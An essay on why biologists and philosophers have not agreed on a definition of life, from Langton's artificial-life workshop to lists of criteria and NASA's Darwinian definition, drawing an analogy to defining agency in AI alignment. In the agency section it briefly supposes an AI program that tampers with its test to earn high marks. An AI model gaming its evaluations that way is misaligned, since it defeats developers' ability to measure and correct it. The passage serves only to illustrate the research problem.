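# The unresolved debate over defining life, and what it suggests about defining agency

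## Artificial life and the need for a definition of life

Biologists and philosophers have no agreed definition of life. Biology textbooks often define it by a list of characteristics such as growth, reproduction and metabolism (the chemical processes by which a system uses matter and energy to build and maintain itself), which is good enough for studying familiar plants and animals. But astrobiologists looking for life on other planets, chemists studying how life began, and people trying to make living things deal with unfamiliar cases, where the lack of a firmer definition is a practical problem. These researchers have proposed many definitions, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Life*, no consensus is in prospect. There is a similar, more recent dispute about agency, which is roughly a system's capacity to act on its surroundings towards goals. Some AI safety researchers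 want a definition of agency, and the history of defining life is an obvious place to look for evidence of how they will fare.

The need for a definition of life is clearest in artificial life, the study of life through systems that people build. Bedau's 2003 review, *Artificial life*, sorts the field by its materials. "Soft" artificial life uses software, "hard" artificial life uses robots and other hardware, and "wet" artificial life uses biochemicals. Bedau traces the field to the mathematician John von Neumann, who designed a pattern on a grid of cells that could build a copy of itself. Christopher Langton, a researcher at Los Alamos National Laboratory, later named the field.

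### The 1987 workshop and its aim

Langton organised the first workshop on artificial life at Los Alamos from 21 to 25 September 1987. In an announcement on the Usenet discussion network that August, Langton (1987) promised demonstrations of "living" artifacts and a $100 prize for the most life-like system in software, hardware or "wetware". Langton reported the following spring in the magazine *Whole Earth Review* that the meeting drew 160 computer scientists, biologists, physicists, anthropologists and others. Przemyslaw Prusinkiewicz won the blue ribbon for a garden of flowers that a computer generated from a few simple principles. Craig Reynolds showed a flock of simulated birds, each following a few instructions about obstacles and neighbours. When the flock met a pillar, it divided and flew around it, although nobody had programmed this manoeuvre. Langton concluded that lifelike behaviour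 comes from many simple parts interacting locally, and that programs with rules for the behaviour of the whole are rigid.

Langton wanted to build such things because biology has only one example of life to study. All known organisms descend from a common ancestor, so a feature they all share may be essential to life or may be an inherited accident. About ten years after the workshop, Langton's *A New Definition of Artificial Life* repeated his aim for the field, which was to place "life-as-we-know-it" within the larger picture of "life-as-it-could-be". He argued that researchers are unlikely to find organisms with a different chemistry soon, so they will have to make some.

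Anyone trying to create a second example of life needs a way to tell whether they have succeeded. The workshop had only an informal test, which Langton summarized as "I'll recognize life when I see it." He compared it with the Turing test, in which a machine passes if a judge cannot tell its conversation from a person's. Models that passed the workshop's test got spontaneous applause. The test is a fair way to award a prize for the most life-like exhibit, but a flower on a screen can win that prize without anyone thinking it is alive.

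Langton later explained why a list of functions does no better at defining life. A dictionary describes life as a quality that shows itself in metabolism, growth, reproduction and adaptation. But an artifact that exhibits all of these is not necessarily alive, just as a black thing is not necessarily a raven even though ravens are black. He suggested that researchers could call such artifacts "animate", treat that as a matter of degree, and study them without deciding whether they are alive. But he also thought the artifacts lacked purpose, since an organism uses its functions for its own ends.

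Eric Silverman and Seth Bullock, then at the University of Leeds, argue in *Empiricism in Artificial Life* (2012) that the project is circular. They distinguish two senses of "artificial". Artificial light is real light that people have produced, whereas artificial lime flavouring only resembles lime. Because physics has a theory that puts sunlight and lamplight in one category, an experiment on a lamp is an experiment on light. A digital organism provides evidence about life only if it is real life in the way that lamplight is real light. Showing this already requires a theory of what life is, but the field had hoped to arrive at that theory by collecting new examples.

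Silverman and Bullock take seriously the reply that other sciences manage without strict definitions. Neuroscientists disrupt small areas of healthy brains with magnetic pulses to imitate the effects of a stroke, and they record from slices of brain removed from rats. Their colleagues accept the results based on informal assumptions. In both cases, however, the researchers start with an undisputed brain and need only argue that their preparation did not spoil it. Artificial life in software starts with an unprogrammed computer, so whatever makes the result alive must come entirely from the programming. Cloning does start with material that is undisputedly alive, but that material comes from life on Earth, so a cloned sheep is another example of the same life and does not help with the shortage of examples.

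Silverman and Bullock suggest that artificial life could borrow a solution from AI. In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon proposed that a physical symbol system has the necessary and sufficient means for intelligent action, and that a suitably programmed computer is such a system. Anyone who accepts both statements can treat a program as a real instance of intelligence. No comparable statement about life has won wide acceptance. Silverman and Bullock add that such a theory need not be correct if the artificial life community finds it compelling. That seems too lenient, because the community's agreement would settle what its members count as data, but outsiders would still want to know whether the data concern life.

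### The strong claim and the weak claim

How much the definition of life matters depends on what a researcher claims about a program. The weak claim is that programs model life and help people understand it, while the strong claim is that some programs are alive, or could be.

The weak claim needs no definition of life. In *Learning from functionalism*, a chapter in the anthology that Bedau and Carol Cleland edited in 2010, the philosopher Elliott Sober points out that engineers use a computer to calculate what happens when a bridge is under stress, "but the computer is not itself a bridge." Population geneticists began running models of this sort in the 1960s, and the value of such work depends on whether the results are interesting.

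In 1986 Langton wrote that the ultimate goal was to build models so lifelike that they stop being models of life and become examples of it. *Perspectives for Strong Artificial Life* (Rennard, 2004) sets out an argument for this possibility that Steen Rasmussen presented at the second workshop. The argument is that a universal computer can simulate any physical process, life is a physical process, and there are criteria that distinguish living from non-living things, so life in a computer is possible. Two of these steps can be disputed. Someone can accept that a computer can simulate every physical process but deny that a simulated process is an instance of that process, since a simulated storm does not make anything wet. The argument also assumes that there are criteria for life, which biologists and philosophers have failed to agree on.

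Critics have questioned whether a simulated organism is alive. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad compared a virtual organism to a virtual furnace, which is not hot. He saw no reason to doubt that a synthetic system could be alive, and confined his doubts to virtual ones. In *The Ontological Basis of Strong Artificial Life*, the philosopher Eric Olson (1997) asked which thing is supposed to be living. He rejected the answer that it is a pattern of pure information, because a pattern cannot change, whereas organisms grow, metabolise and die. If it is an electronic process, he argued, then by the same reasoning an elephant's metabolism is a living thing in addition to the elephant. He found it most defensible to say that the organism is a spidery material object made of some of the computer's metal and silicon, which dies when the program stops. He called this hypothesis bold but not obviously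 absurd.

Langton's answer, as Olson reports it, was that any definition broad enough to include all known biological life will also include certain computer processes, which we must then call alive. A definition that requires carbon chemistry is a counterexample, since it includes all known life but excludes computer processes. Langton would have replied that carbon is just the sort of local accident that artificial life research exists to set aside. He may be right, but he would need a reason to treat carbon as accidental and, say, reproduction as essential, and we cannot get that reason from the one example of life we have.

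### Kinds of definition and what counts against them

People disagree about how to define life partly because they mean different things by "definition". A theoretical definition states conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient, so one counterexample refutes it. Processing energy is not sufficient for life, because fire does it too, and sustaining oneself is not necessary, because parasites depend on their hosts. Whether an imaginary counterexample also counts depends on how much the definition is meant to cover. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) distinguishes definitions with no actual counterexamples from those with no possible ones. "The first President of the United States" picks out George Washington, but somebody else might have held the office, whereas "H₂O" picks out water in every possible circumstance, on the usual philosophical view.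 The weaker standard could be enough for studying life on Earth. Langton's aim of studying life as it could be requires the stronger one, so an imagined organism made of silicon is a fair objection to a definition that requires carbon.

Researchers use a working definition to guide their work, knowing that it has counterexamples, so a single counterexample does not refute it. It fails when it misleads them, for instance into sending a spacecraft to look for the wrong thing, or when another definition serves the same purpose better. A working definition that comes with a test is also called operational.

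A stipulative definition assigns a word a meaning without making any claim about how people used it before, so nobody can refute it. But others may ignore it. If a biologist stipulates that "life" means carbon-based things that reproduce, a colleague who believes silicon life is possible learns how the biologist uses the word, but not whether that belief is wrong. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap described a compromise he called explication, which keeps the central uses of a word and stipulates the rest. Critics of an explication have to show that it doesn't serve the purpose for which it was proposed.

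To define life by example is to point to living things and count whatever is like them as alive. The workshop's test used this method. It fails when people notice different features of the same example, or extend the word to different new cases. Someone who hears a new word while being shown a red block may think it means "red" or "hard". Scientists who have all seen the same dogs and oak trees still disagree about whether viruses are alive.

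The search for a theoretical definition of life assumes that life is a natural kind, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) describes as a grouping that "reflects the structure of the natural world" rather than human interests. Gold is the standard example. Every sample has the same atomic structure, which explains the colour and malleability by which people recognised gold before they knew any chemistry. Knowing that structure also lets chemists predict that untested samples will dissolve in mercury at room temperature. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* contrasts this with "footwear under $100", a category that reflects a shopper's budget. Members of a natural kind can be artificial, so an element made in a laboratory can belong to one, and so could an organism. If life is a natural kind, researchers may discover what living things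 have in common. Otherwise there is no such common nature to find, and the best they can do is agree on a useful boundary.

### Eight test cases

The features associated with life occur together in ordinary organisms, so these organisms are poor evidence about which features matter. Cases with only some of these features are more informative. Eight such cases show most of the differences between definitions.

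Any definition of life must include bacteria, which feed, grow, divide and evolve. A mule, the offspring of a horse and a donkey, is as plainly alive as either parent but is almost always sterile.

A *virus* is genetic material in a protein coat, and it can multiply only by infecting a cell. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records three positions: that viruses are alive, that they are not, and that a virus is alive inside an infected cell but merely a seed outside one. A *prion* is simpler still. It is a misfolded protein that causes other proteins to fold in the same way. Prions can evolve cumulatively, but few biologists consider them alive, because they are so simple and are inactive in most settings.

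A *growing crystal* extends its own pattern by taking in material from its surroundings. Bedau uses this example to caution his own field. Langton built a very small self-copying pattern in a computer, but its copies cannot evolve, so Bedau considers them more like growing crystals than organisms. A *candle flame* takes in fuel and oxygen, gives off waste, and keeps its shape while its matter is constantly replaced. Rennard lists it among things that maintain themselves by consuming energy but are clearly inert.

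The strong claim depends on the *self-copying program*. The best-known examples are in Tierra, a system from the early 1990s in which programs compete for processor time and memory. The *whole biosphere*, which is all the Earth's organisms together with the surroundings they alter, is at the other end of the scale. In 1979 James Lovelock argued that the biosphere, which he called Gaia, regulates itself as a single entity. Critics answered that the Earth could not evolve and that calling it alive was unjustified.

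Some of these cases are stronger tests of a definition than others. Nearly everyone agrees about the bacterium, the mule, the crystal and the flame, so a theoretical definition that misclassifies one of them has a serious problem. Agreement is weaker about the prion, and there is none about the virus, the program or the biosphere. If a definition classifies a virus in a surprising way, that may be a fault in the definition or a discovery, and we cannot determine which from that case alone.

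### Agency, and one debate as a precedent for another

Most people would say that a person has agency and a stone does not, but opinions differ about a thermostat, which switches the heating on and off to hold a room at a set temperature. Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend, want to be able to identify which systems pursue goals and what those goals are. If a program has learned to earn high marks by tampering with its test, it may be pursuing high marks, in which case it will look for another method once its developers block this one. Or it may have picked up a habit that happened to raise its marks, in which case blocking the method could be enough to solve the problem. With a good definition of agency, researchers would know what evidence distinguishes the two cases. Their position resembles that of the artificial life researchers in 1987,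 who were also building candidates for a category that they recognised mainly by eye. But deciding that a bacterium is alive settles the question about life, while researchers who decide that a program is an agent still have to find out what its goals are.

The search for a definition of life has not produced agreement, and one can argue by analogy that the search for a definition of agency probably will not either. The strength of this argument depends on whether the two searches face the same obstacles. If life is hard to define because all known organisms have one ancestor, the analogy is weak, because people can build goal-directed machines of many unrelated designs. The analogy is much stronger if life is hard to define because chemists, astrobiologists and programmers want a definition for different purposes, since economists, biologists and AI researchers also want different things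 from the word "agent". Such a debate can also end without agreement on a theoretical definition. Physicians argued for decades about when a patient is dead, and then adopted the loss of all brain function as their criterion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they did this by deciding which property mattered for their purposes rather than by discovering anything new about dying.

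## Lists of criteria for life

The textbook way to define life is to list properties that living things usually have. If a thing must have every property to count as alive, the list is a theoretical definition, which one counterexample refutes. If it only needs enough of them, whoever uses the list has to decide how many are enough and whether some matter more than others. According to Bedau's chapter *What is life?*, most lists overlap substantially, and people usually regard the properties as typical of life but neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

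Even one seemingly obvious criterion can exclude things that are clearly alive. The biochemist Daniel Koshland recalled a conference where everyone had agreed that the ability to reproduce was essential to life. Then somebody pointed out that a single rabbit would count as dead, because it can't reproduce without a mate.

### Farmer and Belin's eight criteria

According to Rennard, the most famous list in artificial life comes from the physicist J. Doyne Farmer and the lawyer Alletta Belin. In *Artificial Life: The Coming Evolution* (Farmer and Belin, 1990) they predicted that people would create new organisms within a century, so they needed criteria that something artificial could meet. They thought that any single property would either include many non-living things or exclude things that seem alive. They therefore listed eight:

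1. *A pattern in spacetime.* Life is a pattern rather than a particular material object. Our bodies replace most of their cells many times, and the pattern continues.
2. *Self-reproduction*, if not by the organism itself then at least by related organisms. The second clause is there for mules.
3. *Information storage of a self-representation.* Organisms on Earth store a description of themselves in DNA.
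4. *A metabolism*, which takes in matter and energy and turns them into the organism's own pattern and activity. Viruses use the metabolism of other organisms.
5. *Functional interactions with the environment.* An organism responds to changes or anticipates them, and it controls its own internal environment.
6. *Interdependence of parts.* Breaking a rock in two produces two smaller rocks, but breaking an organism in two often kills it.
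7. *Stability under perturbations*, which lets an organism keep its form and go on working in noisy surroundings.
8. *The ability to evolve*, which belongs to a lineage and not to an individual.

Farmer and Belin left out growth because mountains, rust and garbage dumps grow, while many mature organisms do not. They also left out purposeful behaviour, which the biologist Jacques Monod had included in his own list, because it seemed as hard to define as life. They called their list "far from adequate" and did not say how many of the criteria something must meet to count as alive. They preferred to think of life as a matter of degree, with viruses about midway between the living and the non-living.

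Farmer and Belin applied their list to the computer viruses of the time, which spread mainly on floppy disks. A computer virus was a pattern, copied itself, stored a representation of itself, drew on the computer's energy, responded to changes in the computer, and stopped working if someone erased an instruction. It met the criteria of stability and evolution less well, because random changes to its code were almost always destructive and new varieties appeared mostly because programmers wrote them. Farmer and Belin concluded that computer viruses were not fully alive but that later ones might be.

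### Koshland's seven pillars

Koshland published his own list in 2002, of what he called pillars, the principles by which a living system operates. He allowed that life elsewhere might implement them by other mechanisms.

The first pillar is a *program*, an organised plan of the system's ingredients and their interactions, which organisms on Earth keep in their DNA. *Improvisation* is the ability to change the program when the environment changes, as happens through mutation and natural selection. *Compartmentalization* means keeping the ingredients inside a limited volume. Chemical reactions depend on concentration, so diluting the contents of a cell kills it even though every molecule still works. *Energy* has to keep flowing in, because a system with so many reactions would otherwise run down.

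*Regeneration* makes up for wear, as when the heart continually replaces its muscle proteins. *Adaptability* is a fast response that the program already provides for, such as pulling a hand out of a fire, whereas improvisation changes the program itself and takes generations. The last pillar, *seclusion*, keeps the many reactions in a cell from interfering with one another. Enzymes, the proteins that speed up particular reactions, do this by acting only on the molecules they fit.

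The lists share the criteria of stored information, energy, response to surroundings and evolution. They differ most on reproduction. Farmer and Belin make it a separate criterion, while Koshland treats it as a form of regeneration, in which an organism that cannot repair itself perfectly starts over with a new generation. He thought an organism with perfect repair could live forever and do without offspring if it had another way to improvise.

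The other large difference is that Koshland requires a container and separate reaction pathways, which Farmer and Belin do not. These two extra pillars solve problems that arise when thousands of chemicals share a small space. A program in a computer's memory cannot be diluted, so it is unclear what would count as its container. Koshland hoped his list would help people trying to create artificial life, but it suits those who work with chemicals better than those who write software.

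### Scoring five cases

The table applies Farmer and Belin's criteria to five of the test cases. The scores are the author's own judgements, not Farmer and Belin's. A case gets 1 if it has the property, ½ if it has it partly or with outside help, and 0 if it lacks it. The self-copying program is the kind found in Tierra, where programs mutate without a programmer's help.

| Criterion (author's scores) | Bacterium | Mule | Virus | Self-copying program | Candle flame |
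|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern in spacetime | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Self-reproduction | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ |
| Stored self-representation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Metabolism | 1 | 1 | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| Functional interactions | 1 | 1 | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Interdependence of parts | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Stability | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ | 1 |
| Ability to evolve | 1 | ½ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | **8** | **7½** | **7** | **6½** | **4** |

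Several of these scores are debatable. The mule gets half a point for evolution because it descends from evolving lineages but will not continue them. The virus and the program get half a point for metabolism because a cell or a computer does the work for them. The flame gets a full point for metabolism because it converts wax and oxygen into its own pattern, which is all that Farmer and Belin's wording requires. It gets half a point for reproduction because it can light another candle but passes on no traits.

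In *¿Es la vida un género natural?* ("Is life a natural kind?") (Diéguez, 2008), the philosopher Antonio Diéguez shows that what counts as having a metabolism depends on how the word is defined. If it means any exchange of matter and energy, a burning match has one. Biology textbooks usually mean chemical changes that enzymes speed up. That definition excludes the match, but it would also exclude life on another planet that didn't use enzymes, as some might not. Diéguez also takes Farmer and Belin's list to exclude viruses, both biological and digital, because they have no metabolism of their own. Farmer and Belin had accepted a borrowed metabolism, so the same eight criteria give opposite answers depending on who applies them.

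The totals put the cases in a plausible order, but which ones count as alive depends on the pass mark. If it is 8, only the bacterium counts, and the list wrongly excludes the mule. Lowering it to 7½ adds the mule, 7 adds the virus, and 6½ adds the program. Any pass mark above 4 excludes the flame, so the list is good at separating a flame from an organism, but it doesn't help with the virus and the program, which are the cases people disagree about.

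Changing the weights also changes the result. Someone who thinks life is mainly about heredity might give triple weight to reproduction and evolution, while someone who thinks it is mainly about self-maintenance might give it to metabolism and stability.

| Weighting (author's scores) | Bacterium | Mule | Virus | Self-copying program | Candle flame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All items equal, out of 8 | 8 | 7½ | 7 | 6½ | 4 |
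| Reproduction and evolution tripled, out of 12 | 12 | 10½ | 11 | 10½ | 5 |
| Metabolism and stability tripled, out of 12 | 12 | 11½ | 10 | 8½ | 8 |

Suppose the pass mark is three quarters of the available points. The program passes with equal weights and with extra weight on heredity, but it fails with extra weight on self-maintenance, where it scores only half a point more than the flame. With extra weight on heredity, the virus scores higher than the mule, a ranking few biologists would accept. The list provides no basis for choosing the right weighting.

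Weighting criteria equally is also a choice, because the result depends on how finely a list divides the features of life. Diéguez compares Farmer and Belin's criteria with those in a zoology textbook and finds five features in common. He thinks these reduce to two, lasting complex organisation and reproduction with heritable variation. Four of Farmer and Belin's eight criteria fall under each. But listing heredity and variation as separate criteria would give reproduction more weight, even if nothing new had been learned about life.

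### What a list leaves unexplained

People could settle how much weight to give each property if they knew why the properties occur together. *The Nature of Life* (Bedau, 1996) compares a list of life's properties to a medical syndrome, a set of symptoms that doctors often see together without knowing why. Doctors look for an underlying cause, and sometimes they find one. Bedau thinks biologists should do the same, and settle for a loose cluster of properties only after every more unified account has failed. His own candidate for the underlying cause is a process of continual adaptation.

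The objection applies to Farmer and Belin more than to Koshland, who gives a reason for most of his pillars. A system with many reactions wears out, so it needs regeneration, and its reactions would interfere with one another, so it needs seclusion. These reasons explain why a chemical system with a metabolism would need several of the other properties, but not why anything should have the whole set.

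Without such an explanation, disputes over lists tend to repeat without being resolved. *The dialectic of life* (2012) describes a predictable pattern in which one side offers a mixed set of criteria, and the other replies that some are unnecessary or that together they are not enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that textbook definitions of life may classify things by their similarity to an ideal example. A list specifies only which similarities matter, but the encyclopedia argues that for such a concept to be useful in science, we also need to know how much they matter and why.

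Lists are also based only on life on Earth. Farmer and Belin did not require carbon or cells, but they still drew their eight properties from organisms on Earth. Rennard raises this objection specifically to reproduction and evolution as criteria. More abstract wording does not solve the problem. "Stores a representation of itself" could apply to a robot or an alien, but we have no evidence that every living thing must do it.

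### Life as a cluster kind

Diéguez thinks lists work better than these objections suggest. He argues that a natural kind does not need necessary and sufficient conditions, so the failure to find them for life does not show, as many people infer, that life is not a natural kind. He takes his alternative account of natural kinds from the philosopher Richard Boyd, who developed it partly to make sense of biological species.

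No single trait makes an animal a tiger. A tiger can be born without stripes or lose a leg, but tigers share many traits, and an animal that has some of them very probably has the rest. The traits occur together because tigers inherit them from common ancestors and keep mixing them by interbreeding. Boyd called such a group a homeostatic property cluster, and "cluster kind" means the same thing here. "Homeostatic" refers to the underlying causes that keep the properties together. Members can lack some of the properties, and there may be cases where nobody can decide whether something is a member.

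If life is a cluster kind, a list of criteria describes the cluster incompletely, and exceptions do not refute the list. A mule belongs to the cluster even though it lacks one property, the ability to reproduce, and a virus may be a borderline case. Diéguez concludes that the lists in biology textbooks are what we should expect given the nature of life, not a sign of failure. He also distinguishes a cluster kind from an arbitrary collection, because researchers can investigate why the properties of a cluster kind occur together.

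Diéguez leaves it to research to discover what holds these properties together in the case of life, but there are two obvious candidates. One is common descent. If the last common ancestor of all known organisms had all eight properties, its descendants could have inherited them, with natural selection removing those that lost something vital. That would explain why the properties cluster on Earth. But it would make life a local kind, like the tiger, and an unrelated organism on another planet would not count as alive however similar it was.

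The other possible explanation for why these properties occur together is that they depend on one another. Copying an organism takes energy and materials, which a metabolism supplies. A complicated metabolism depends on catalysts that wear out, so it needs stored instructions for making more. If dependencies like these hold in any chemistry, they would tend to produce the same cluster of properties on other planets, which is what a general definition of life requires. The evidence for this is weak so far. Diéguez himself reports that nobody has a satisfactory explanation of how self-copying molecules could give rise to a metabolism, or how a network of reactions could come to carry heritable information. The properties might still support each other once they are all present, but that is a weaker claim than that their dependencies tend to produce the cluster.

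The second candidate would also give a better way to judge the self-copying program than adding up its points. A program in Tierra can copy itself and evolve without a metabolism of its own because the computer supplies its energy. If the properties of life cluster in organisms because they depend on one another, that cause does not operate in the same way in Tierra. The program would then have several of the properties without the cause that unites them, which is a reason to exclude it despite its score of 6½ out of 8.

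So Boyd's theory answers the complaint about explanation only in outline. It implies that there is a cause to look for, but until we know the cause, we still cannot choose the weights. Some philosophers, including Matthew Slater, don't require a mechanism and ask only that the properties reliably occur together. This makes it easier for life to qualify as a cluster kind, but it gives up the explanation Bedau asked for. And if researchers do find the mechanism, they could define life by it and would no longer need the list.

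The theory helps less with the lists' restriction to life on Earth. It makes a list easier to revise, since an alien organism without DNA or enzymes would lead biologists to redraw the cluster and would not refute a definition. But we would expect organisms on Earth to share these properties whether they inherited them from a common ancestor or the properties depend on one another, so studying more of those organisms is a poor way to distinguish these explanations. Better evidence would come from an unrelated form of life, or from a laboratory experiment in which a chemical system with some of the properties acquired the others.

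## The Darwinian working definition used by NASA

The best-known definition of life in astrobiology is "a self-sustaining chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution." It replaces lists of criteria with a single process, evolution, and treats most other properties on those lists as requirements for evolution or products of it. People call it the NASA definition, although NASA never officially adopted it.

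### The panel and the foreword

Around 1992 John Rummel, who managed NASA's exobiology programme, asked an advisory group of 12 scientists to write a plan for the field. One of them was Gerald Joyce, who studies the origin of life. In *Forming a Definition for Life* (Mullen, 2013), an interview on NASA's website, Joyce recalled that the group kept talking about finding life and making it, and eventually asked what life was. They thought a rigorous definition was impossible because "life" is a popular word and not a scientific term, but they wanted a working definition to know what they were discussing. Joyce believes he suggested the phrase "self-sustaining chemical system". Steven Benner of the Foundation for Applied Molecular Evolution called the result "very Saganesque" and told Flam (2012) that the astronomer Carl Sagan also had some influence on the panel.

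The plan was an internal document. Most scientists learned of the definition in 1994, when Joyce mentioned it in his foreword to *Origins of Life: The Central Concepts*, a collection of classic papers. They cited the foreword, so Joyce got the credit. The biochemist Jack Szostak describes him as the panel's chair, though Joyce says Dick Young chaired it. According to Joyce, nobody voted on the definition, and NASA does not use it to decide which research to fund or which instruments to send into space.

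### What Darwinian evolution requires

A population evolves by natural selection when its members differ (variation), offspring inherit some of these differences (heredity), and the inherited differences affect how many offspring each member leaves (differences in reproductive success).

Suppose one in a hundred bacteria in a flask can resist a drug, and the drug kills half the others in each generation before they divide. If *p* is the resistant share now, the share in the next generation is *p* / (*p* + ½(1 − *p*)). This share rises from 1 percent to about 2 percent in one generation and to about 91 percent in ten. If all the bacteria were equally resistant, there would be nothing to select. If resistance appeared at random in one newborn in a hundred, whatever its parent was like, every generation would start again at 1 percent. Without the drug, resistant bacteria would leave no more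 offspring than the rest, so their share would not grow.

These conditions exclude a candle flame, which has no heredity because the size and colour of a new flame depend on its own wick and wax. They also exclude an ordinary crystal, because its fragments do not pass on differences that affect how well they grow. Some crystals might meet the conditions, however. *Defining Lyfe in the Universe* (Bartlett and Wong, 2020) describes a hypothesis that life began with clay minerals, whose defects carry over from layer to layer and into the pieces when a crystal breaks. If those defects also affected growth, the clay could evolve.

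Joyce argues that the word "evolution" already covers most of what the lists contain. Evolution requires reproduction and mutation, and reproduction requires a flow of energy, which implies some form of metabolism. Compartments, movement and responses to stimuli are adaptations that evolution produces. This partly explains why the properties of life occur together, which a list does not. It also changes their relative importance. Koshland made compartments one of his seven pillars, whereas Joyce treats them as something an evolving system may acquire.

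The evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith proposed a definition with fewer conditions than NASA's: "any population of entities which has the properties of multiplication, heredity and variation" (quoted in Hazen, *Genesis*, 2005). Viruses and the self-copying programs in Tierra satisfy this definition. Whether they also satisfy NASA's depends on its additional conditions.

### "Self-sustaining": viruses and parasites

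Joyce told Mullen that the word "self-sustaining" causes the most confusion. No organism sustains itself in the ordinary sense, because all organisms need energy from outside. Joyce takes the word to mean that the system contains all the information it needs to evolve. A virus fails this test because it evolves only with the help of a host cell, but the virus and the cell together pass. The test also excludes RNA (a chemical relative of DNA) that chemists evolve in a test tube, because they copy it with protein enzymes, which evolved in organisms and viruses and cannot evolve in the tube. A prion should fail too, because the proteins it misfolds come from the host's genes.

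Benner explains "self-sustaining" differently. In *Q&A* (Benner, 2010), he reports that the panellists meant only that life must not depend on an intelligent being, such as a gardener or a keeper, to look after it. An infected cell is not an intelligent being, so a virus qualifies on this reading. The two readings give opposite answers about the virus, which may be why the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says only that the definition "might include viruses". Benner's reading also has difficulty with domesticated species such as the silk moth, which is plainly alive but can no longer survive without people.

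Parasites are a problem for Joyce's reading. A tapeworm fits it better than a virus does, because a tapeworm has its own genes for copying DNA and takes only food and shelter from its host. But food and information are hard to separate. People need vitamin C but cannot make it, and the instructions for making it are in the genes of plants and other animals. When Mullen objected that all organisms depend on one another, Joyce replied that the information only has to be somewhere in the collective system.

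That reply works, but it makes the system larger. Someone who applied it strictly would have to keep adding species until the system was an ecosystem, or perhaps the whole biosphere. The biosphere would then be one of the clearest examples of life, although critics of Lovelock denied that it was alive. *Varieties of Living Things* (Dupré and O'Malley, 2009) accepts this kind of dependence. Its central claim is that life arises when things that form lineages collaborate in metabolism. A virus forms lineages, so its reliance on a cell's metabolism would not by itself disqualify it.

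### "Chemical": programs

The panel discussed whether life had to be chemical. Artificial life in computers was new at the time, and the plan encouraged such work as far as it helped people understand chemical life. Joyce says the definition is restricted to chemical systems because NASA does not expect to find supercomputers on Mars.

This is a good reason to include "chemical" in a working definition for planetary exploration, but it is not evidence that a program cannot be alive. Langton's demand for a reason to treat carbon as essential also applies to chemistry in general. An artificial life researcher can therefore accept the definition for NASA's purposes and drop "chemical" elsewhere. Mullen's introduction to the interview leaves the word out.

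Dropping the word "chemical" from the definition might not be enough for the programs in Tierra to count as alive. They evolve, but they run on a processor that engineers designed and that does not evolve with them. If the processor is like the borrowed enzymes in the test tube, the programs are not self-sustaining in Joyce's sense. They may be self-sustaining if the processor is more like the laws of chemistry, which no organism has to supply for itself. The definition does not settle which comparison is right.

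### "System": the mule and the lone organism

A mule cannot have offspring, so it seems incapable of Darwinian evolution. Chodasewicz (2013), in *Evolution, reproduction and definition of life*, calls this "mule's problem" one of the major arguments against the definition. The same objection applies to fertile animals because, as Farmer and Belin noted, lineages evolve, not individuals.

The usual reply is that the definition applies to systems, so individuals do not have to satisfy it. Joyce says the living system is a population or even an ecology. An individual might look capable of evolving but be dead, a fossil, or unable to find a mate. On this view, neither the mule nor Koshland's single rabbit is a counterexample.

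However, the reply doesn't define a living individual. Belonging to a living system or coming from one isn't enough to make an individual alive, because a dead mule has the same ancestors as a living one and would also qualify. We need another property to tell them apart, and the obvious candidate is that the living mule maintains itself.

*What Does "the RNA World" Mean to "the Origin of Life"?* (Ma, 2017) proposes splitting the definition in two for this reason. A *life form* is a form of matter capable of Darwinian evolution, and a *living entity* is a self-sustaining chemical system, which in nature results from evolution and may evolve further. The mule is therefore a living entity, but its carcass is not. However, "self-sustaining" now refers to an individual maintaining itself, whereas Joyce used it for the information in a population. Ma's proposal thus accommodates the mule by making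 metabolism a separate requirement again, which loses some of the simplicity that made the Darwinian definition attractive.

The focus on populations is harmless if the question is whether there is life on Mars, because that question is about the whole planet. It matters more to someone who has built one artificial cell and wants to know whether that cell is alive.

### "Capable of": evolution that nobody has seen

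A spacecraft is unlikely to observe evolution on another planet, because it has limited time and power and nobody knows how long a Martian generation would last. Joyce says that the panel chose the words "capable of" so that researchers would not have to observe a population evolving.

To apply the definition, scientists looking for life beyond Earth need evidence that a system is capable of Darwinian evolution. Biologists detect small amounts of DNA by copying it, a method that could miss a different genetic material. Joyce mentions a suggestion to look for molecules with repeating units whose charges or shapes vary irregularly, as the letters in a text do, because such molecules could store information. Finding one would be suggestive, but it would not show that the molecule was copying itself or that its variations affected its success. The Viking landers, which looked for life on Mars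 in 1976, tested for metabolism instead.

One proposed rewording would have NASA recognise life only in a system "demonstrating" evolution by natural selection. This would reduce the risk of a false discovery, but a lander could have a live bacterium under its microscope and be unable to report life.

"Capable" also leaves open how much evolution is enough. Joyce's laboratory produced a system of RNA enzymes (RNA molecules that speed up reactions) that copied themselves and evolved. The system contained all the information it needed, so it seemed to satisfy every clause. But in 2013 Joyce declined to call it life because it had not evolved any new functions. Some scientists would require "open-ended" evolution, but Joyce considers that too demanding, since a large enough asteroid would end evolution on Earth too. He prefers "broadly pluripotential", meaning able to adapt in many ways, and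 admits that "broadly" is vague.

The RNA system poses a more serious difficulty than the mule. It was a real candidate that met the definition as written, yet the scientist most closely associated with the definition rejected it. He evidently also required that evolution let a system invent ways of coping with unexpected change. Adding that requirement makes life a matter of degree, so somebody has to choose a threshold.

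*How to Build a Biological Machine Using Engineering Materials and Methods* (2020) notes that the NASA definition concerns a system's future capacity to evolve, but that some people also require an evolutionary history. Under that requirement, nothing built from scratch would count as alive, however closely it resembled a bacterium. The NASA definition avoids this consequence, which is an advantage for anyone trying to make life in a laboratory.

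### Benner's defence

In *Defining Life*, Benner (2010) argues that a definition gets its meaning from a theory, so we should judge definitions of life by the theories of life behind them. He therefore studies astrobiologists as an anthropologist might, inferring what they believe about life from the missions they design. *Towards origins of virtual artificial life* (2025) infers from this view that the theory behind NASA's definition limits astrobiologists' search to chemical networks that can support Darwinian evolution.

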